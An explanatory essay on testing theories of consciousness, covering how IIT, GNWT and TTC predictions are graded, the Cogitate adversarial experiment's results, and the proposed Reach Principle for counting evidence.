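| Waves evoked by a stimulus | Peripheral (early wave) | Mantle (P3b) | Orthogonal |

The autocorrelation window is how long a signal stays similar to itself. According to TTC, the brain needs a balance of long and short windows to combine some inputs and keep others apart. If these windows were unrelated to consciousness, that would be strong evidence against TTC but would barely count against IIT or GNWT.

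Chis-Ciure and colleagues consider Lempel-Ziv complexity better suited to a comparison, because a failed prediction would count against any of the three theories and the theories seem to predict different things. When someone becomes conscious of a stimulus, complexity should rise within about 300 milliseconds according to IIT and somewhat later according to GNWT. According to TTC, it should fall below its pre-stimulus level. One experiment could test all three predictions if it also recorded the pre-stimulus level, which most of the work linked to IIT and GNWT did not do.

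The prediction for IIT is less secure than the grade suggests. It comes largely from PCI research, which compares people in different global states. Someone could accept all of that research without expecting complexity to rise when an awake person notices a picture.

Anatomical correlates are a problem because IIT and GNWT both explain consciousness in terms of a particular region or network, whereas TTC starts from the whole brain and treats each region as part of a global pattern. Evidence that the prefrontal cortex is involved in consciousness could therefore fit both GNWT and TTC. Comparing the front and back of the brain can still help separate IIT from GNWT, but it is nearly useless for testing TTC.

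### Who does the grading?

Chis-Ciure and colleagues suggest that a theory's proponents propose the first grades and outside experts then review them. If people disagree, they could use the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds until their views come closer together. Expert panels would revise the grades as the evidence and theories changed.

None of this happened in the 2024 paper, whose three authors reviewed the literature and assigned the grades themselves. One of them, Georg Northoff, developed TTC. They infer that IIT and GNWT would both link consciousness to longer autocorrelation windows, although neither theory covers the subject in much detail. But studies have found abnormally long windows when people lose consciousness, so existing evidence already contradicts the prediction assigned to TTC's rivals. The low grade reduces how much this counts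 against them, but a supporter of IIT could fairly reply that the prediction was never part of the theory.

Anonymous voting would reduce the influence of any one person, but I doubt it could make the grading fully neutral.

A theory's supporters know most about what it can give up and still be the same theory, because that depends partly on the theory itself. But they also have a reason to call a measure peripheral if they expect it to produce an unfavorable result.

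Different ways of grading predictions can also give different answers. Chis-Ciure points out that in 2024 Negro judged the Cogitate predictions to be quite peripheral, because they rest on many assumptions about how the brain implements each theory. In 2026 Negro and others mapped how IIT's claims depend on one another, and one of the same predictions had the highest importance score of any neural prediction on the map. Both judgements may be right, since a prediction can be well connected to the rest of a theory and still be easy to abandon.

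### What the Cogitate experiment found

Both camps accepted the predictions before the experiment. Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly, who represented IIT, and Stanislas Dehaene, who represented GNWT, co-wrote *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). Other researchers collected and analysed the data.

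Of the 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few targets. In each block of trials, half of the pictures came from categories irrelevant to the task, which helped the researchers separate seeing a picture from using it for the task. They used about a third of the MRI and MEG data to settle their methods and kept the rest for the test.

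The first prediction concerned where the brain holds information about what a person sees. Using data from the implanted electrodes, the program distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy in the back of the cortex and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex, so both theories passed this part. The program could also use activity in the back of the cortex to tell which way a face was turned. It could not do this with electrode or MRI data from the prefrontal cortex, and with MEG data from that region its accuracy was only 35%, where guessing would give 33%. This is awkward for GNWT, because people presumably saw which way the faces were turned.

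The second prediction concerned the timing of brain activity during an experience. IIT predicted activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the picture stayed on the screen, and 25 of 657 electrodes there showed it. That was enough for the prediction to pass, although information about a face's orientation faded after half a second. GNWT predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern in the planned analysis, though ten electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect it. The MEG data did not clearly support either theory's account of timing.

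### The third prediction

The third prediction concerned synchrony between brain areas. Some areas respond more to faces or to objects than to other pictures. IIT's proponents predicted that these areas would stay synchronised with V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex, throughout the experience. GNWT's proponents predicted that the same areas would synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared.

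The researchers chose a measure called pairwise phase consistency (PPC). It shows whether one area's rhythm lags behind another's by the same part of a cycle on every trial. If θⱼ is the lag on trial j, then

PPC = the average of cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all pairs of trials j and k

Suppose the lags on three trials are 20°, 20° and 80°. The pairs differ by 0°, 60° and 60°, and the cosines of these differences are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so PPC, their average, is about 0.67. PPC is 1 if the lag never changes, and close to 0 over many trials if the lags are random. The strength of the rhythms doesn't affect it.

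Both theories' predictions failed on this measure. The synchrony that Ferrante and colleagues found was early, brief and limited to frequencies below about 25 cycles per second. Most of it seemed to come from the brain areas' separate responses to the picture. If two areas each respond at a fixed delay, their rhythms will line up on every trial even if neither affects the other.

Phase is hard to estimate from recordings that combine the activity of many neurons, so the team then tried dynamic functional connectivity (DFC), which detects whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together. The table compares the results from the implanted electrodes when the pictures were irrelevant to the task.

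| Connection | PPC (planned) | DFC (exploratory) |
|---|---|---|
| With V1 and V2, as IIT predicted | Brief, low frequencies only | Brief for objects, scarce for faces |
| With the prefrontal cortex, as GNWT predicted | None at the predicted time | Present at the predicted time, in the gamma band |

If DFC had been the planned measure, GNWT might well have passed and IIT would still have failed. That isn't a good reason to declare GNWT the winner, because the team turned to DFC only after finding nothing with PPC. The MEG results also differed, with DFC appearing at lower frequencies, and the results for task-relevant pictures were inconsistent across recording methods.

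The frequency band caused a separate problem. Ferrante and colleagues describe IIT as predicting synchrony in the gamma band, which is closely linked to the firing of neurons. But Chis-Ciure found that the summary table in the preregistration, the plan filed before the final analysis, did not make gamma a condition for passing. If synchrony had lasted at low frequencies, the two sides could have argued indefinitely about whether IIT had passed, but the low-frequency synchrony did not last either.

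### How the two camps replied

IIT's proponents accepted that the third prediction had no support, but denied that the data were good enough to test it. Only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The team had also relaxed a rule that limited the analysis to electrodes with sustained activity, though it got similar results when it applied the rule. The proponents also doubted the MEG data, and suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies. They thought the first two results supported their view that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness.

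The complaint about electrodes seems fair. For the implanted electrodes, the Bayes factors in favour of no lasting synchrony ranged from 1.15 (almost no evidence) to 4.9 (moderate evidence). The MEG evidence against gamma synchrony was somewhat stronger, so the result still counts against IIT, but not decisively.

Dehaene took the DFC results and the prefrontal response when a picture appeared as confirmation of GNWT. He attributed the unfavourable results to limited electrode coverage and coarse signals. He also questioned an assumption both sides had agreed to, that people experienced each picture for as long as it was on the screen.

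### The Reach Principle

In this pattern, which Chis-Ciure calls a ratchet, supporters credit a success to the whole theory but blame a failure on a technical detail. The revised index of November 2026 is meant to stop it. Before the experiment, researchers would record what each possible result would count against and what the theory's supporters had agreed to change. Under the Reach Principle, already applied to Ψ, a success then counts only in favor of the parts of the theory that the matching failure would have counted against.

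The argument for the principle starts from probability. Suppose synchrony has a 70% chance under one theory and a 40% chance under its rival. A lack of synchrony then has a 30% chance under the first theory and a 60% chance under the rival. For someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely, finding synchrony raises the first theory's probability from 50% to about 64%, and not finding it lowers that probability to about 33%. If not finding synchrony left the probabilities unchanged, synchrony would have to be equally likely under both theories, and finding it wouldn't change them either.

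The gain and the loss need not be equal. If a theory gives a surprising result a 5% chance and its rival gives it 0.1%, finding the result multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by 50, while not finding it reduces them by only about 5%. Theorists can therefore be right to treat a success as strong evidence for their theory and a failure as weak evidence against it. Chis-Ciure accepts this and requires only that some possible result would have counted against the claim. But proponents could then formally satisfy the principle by listing their central claim as at risk, even if the risk is too small to matter.

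For IIT's third prediction, the principle would work as follows.

| What a failure would count against | The most a success could support |
|---|---|
| Only the use of PPC | PPC works in this setting |
| The claim about lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex | That claim |
| The claim that consciousness is integrated cause-effect structure | That claim |

The preregistered test covered the claim about synchrony but not IIT's central claim. If the data were good enough, the failed prediction counts only against the claim about synchrony. If the data were inadequate, as IIT's proponents argue, it counts against neither claim. But if the prediction had succeeded, nothing in the preregistration would have prevented them from presenting the result as support for the whole theory.

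IIT's supporters can predict synchrony at a lower frequency next time, but their earlier prediction would still have failed, and the new one would need new data. The same applies to GNWT's supporters if they prefer DFC.

The Reach Principle would not have settled the main dispute, which was about whether the data were good enough. Chis-Ciure leaves data quality to a separate rule, which the two sides would also have to agree on in advance. Requiring a minimum number of electrodes in V1 and V2 might have prevented more argument than the Reach Principle would have.

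The principle also applies to PCI, which Chis-Ciure and colleagues describe as an indirect stand-in based on only two of IIT's five requirements for a conscious system. If PCI had failed to separate wakefulness from deep sleep, IIT's supporters could reasonably have blamed the stand-in. To the extent that they would have blamed it, they can't count PCI's success as support for IIT's central claim.

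### Testing parts instead of whole theories

*A construct-first approach to consciousness science* starts from the same complaint, that theorists respond to a failed prediction by revising a detail and keeping the central idea. It proposes studying simpler processes instead of whole theories, including the strength of a neural signal, how long it lasts and how widely feedback spreads through the brain. Recurrent processing theory links consciousness to intermediate levels of all three, while GNWT requires higher levels. Researchers could find out which combinations of levels go with consciousness without first choosing between the theories.

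Research on working memory shows how this can help. Workspace theorists have often explained the workspace in terms of working memory. Experiments then suggested that people can keep information in working memory with weak neural activity, or even without continuous activity. Workspace theorists now include in the workspace only the items that a person is attending to and actively maintaining. They could make the idea more precise without a test that decided between their theory and a rival.

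The paper describes these simpler processes as a "common, theory-neutral perspective", but they suit some theories better than others. IIT doesn't require strong or lasting activity, or any activity at all, because what matters is how the parts of a system could affect one another. The shared perspective therefore leaves out much of IIT, one of the two theories in the Cogitate experiment.

Measuring the parts separately also doesn't show which combinations indicate consciousness. Suppose a signal is fairly strong and lasts for a while, but feedback stays within the visual areas. A supporter of recurrent processing theory would say the person is conscious of the stimulus, and a workspace theorist would say the person isn't yet. Asking the person may not help, because a report would require the signal to spread. Even if the measurements were neutral in origin and formula, the two theorists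 would still disagree about how to interpret them.

### Can agreement between opponents replace neutrality?

Opponents don't need a neutral measure if they can agree on one that both consider fair. This partly worked in the Cogitate experiment. Neither camp could switch to a more favourable measure without anyone noticing, and both accepted that the planned analysis had not supported their third prediction. This was an improvement, since the ConTraSt database showed that few experiments in the field had challenged a theory. But the two camps had not agreed clearly enough on the frequency band or on how much data the test needed.

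A shared assumption can cause more trouble, because neither side has a reason to test it. In a separate experiment, the Cogitate team used a surprise memory test to confirm that people were conscious of the pictures, even those irrelevant to the task, but this doesn't show that the experience lasted as long as the picture. If people soon stop experiencing an unchanging picture, lasting activity at the back of the cortex may reflect what is on the screen rather than what they experience. All the pictures were also easy to see, so the researchers could not compare seen pictures with unseen ones.

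The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes the field's current impasse to the broader assumption that waking life consists of a stream of conscious representations. If that assumption is wrong, two camps that share it could agree on every detail of an experiment and still be asking the wrong question.

Agreement between two camps also leaves out other theories. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that such an experiment tests a class of predictions rather than a single theory. Recurrent processing theory shares some of IIT's predictions about the back of the cortex, and some higher-order theories share GNWT's predictions about the prefrontal cortex. A test that both IIT and recurrent processing theory would pass gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

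Including supporters of more theories would help, but would probably leave fewer measures that all of them considered fair. Adding TTC already makes the contest between front-of-brain and back-of-brain theories much less useful, and supporters of brainstem theories could object to any metric of cortical activity.

The next experiments may make agreement harder. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can record from single neurons more freely in animals than in people, but animals can't describe what they experience. Supporters of the two theories could agree to treat a certain behaviour as a sign of consciousness and still be wrong.

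Opponents are also unlikely to test something that neither theory covers in much detail. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige looked at a selection of experiments on the contents of consciousness that addressed particular theories. By their main criterion, none studied pleasant or unpleasant experience, and by their loosest one, 6 of 57 did. They did not try to cover the whole field, so the true share may be higher. Still, an unresponsive patient's family may care most about whether the patient is in pain, and they might learn very little about that from even a perfectly fair contest over how people see faces and objects.
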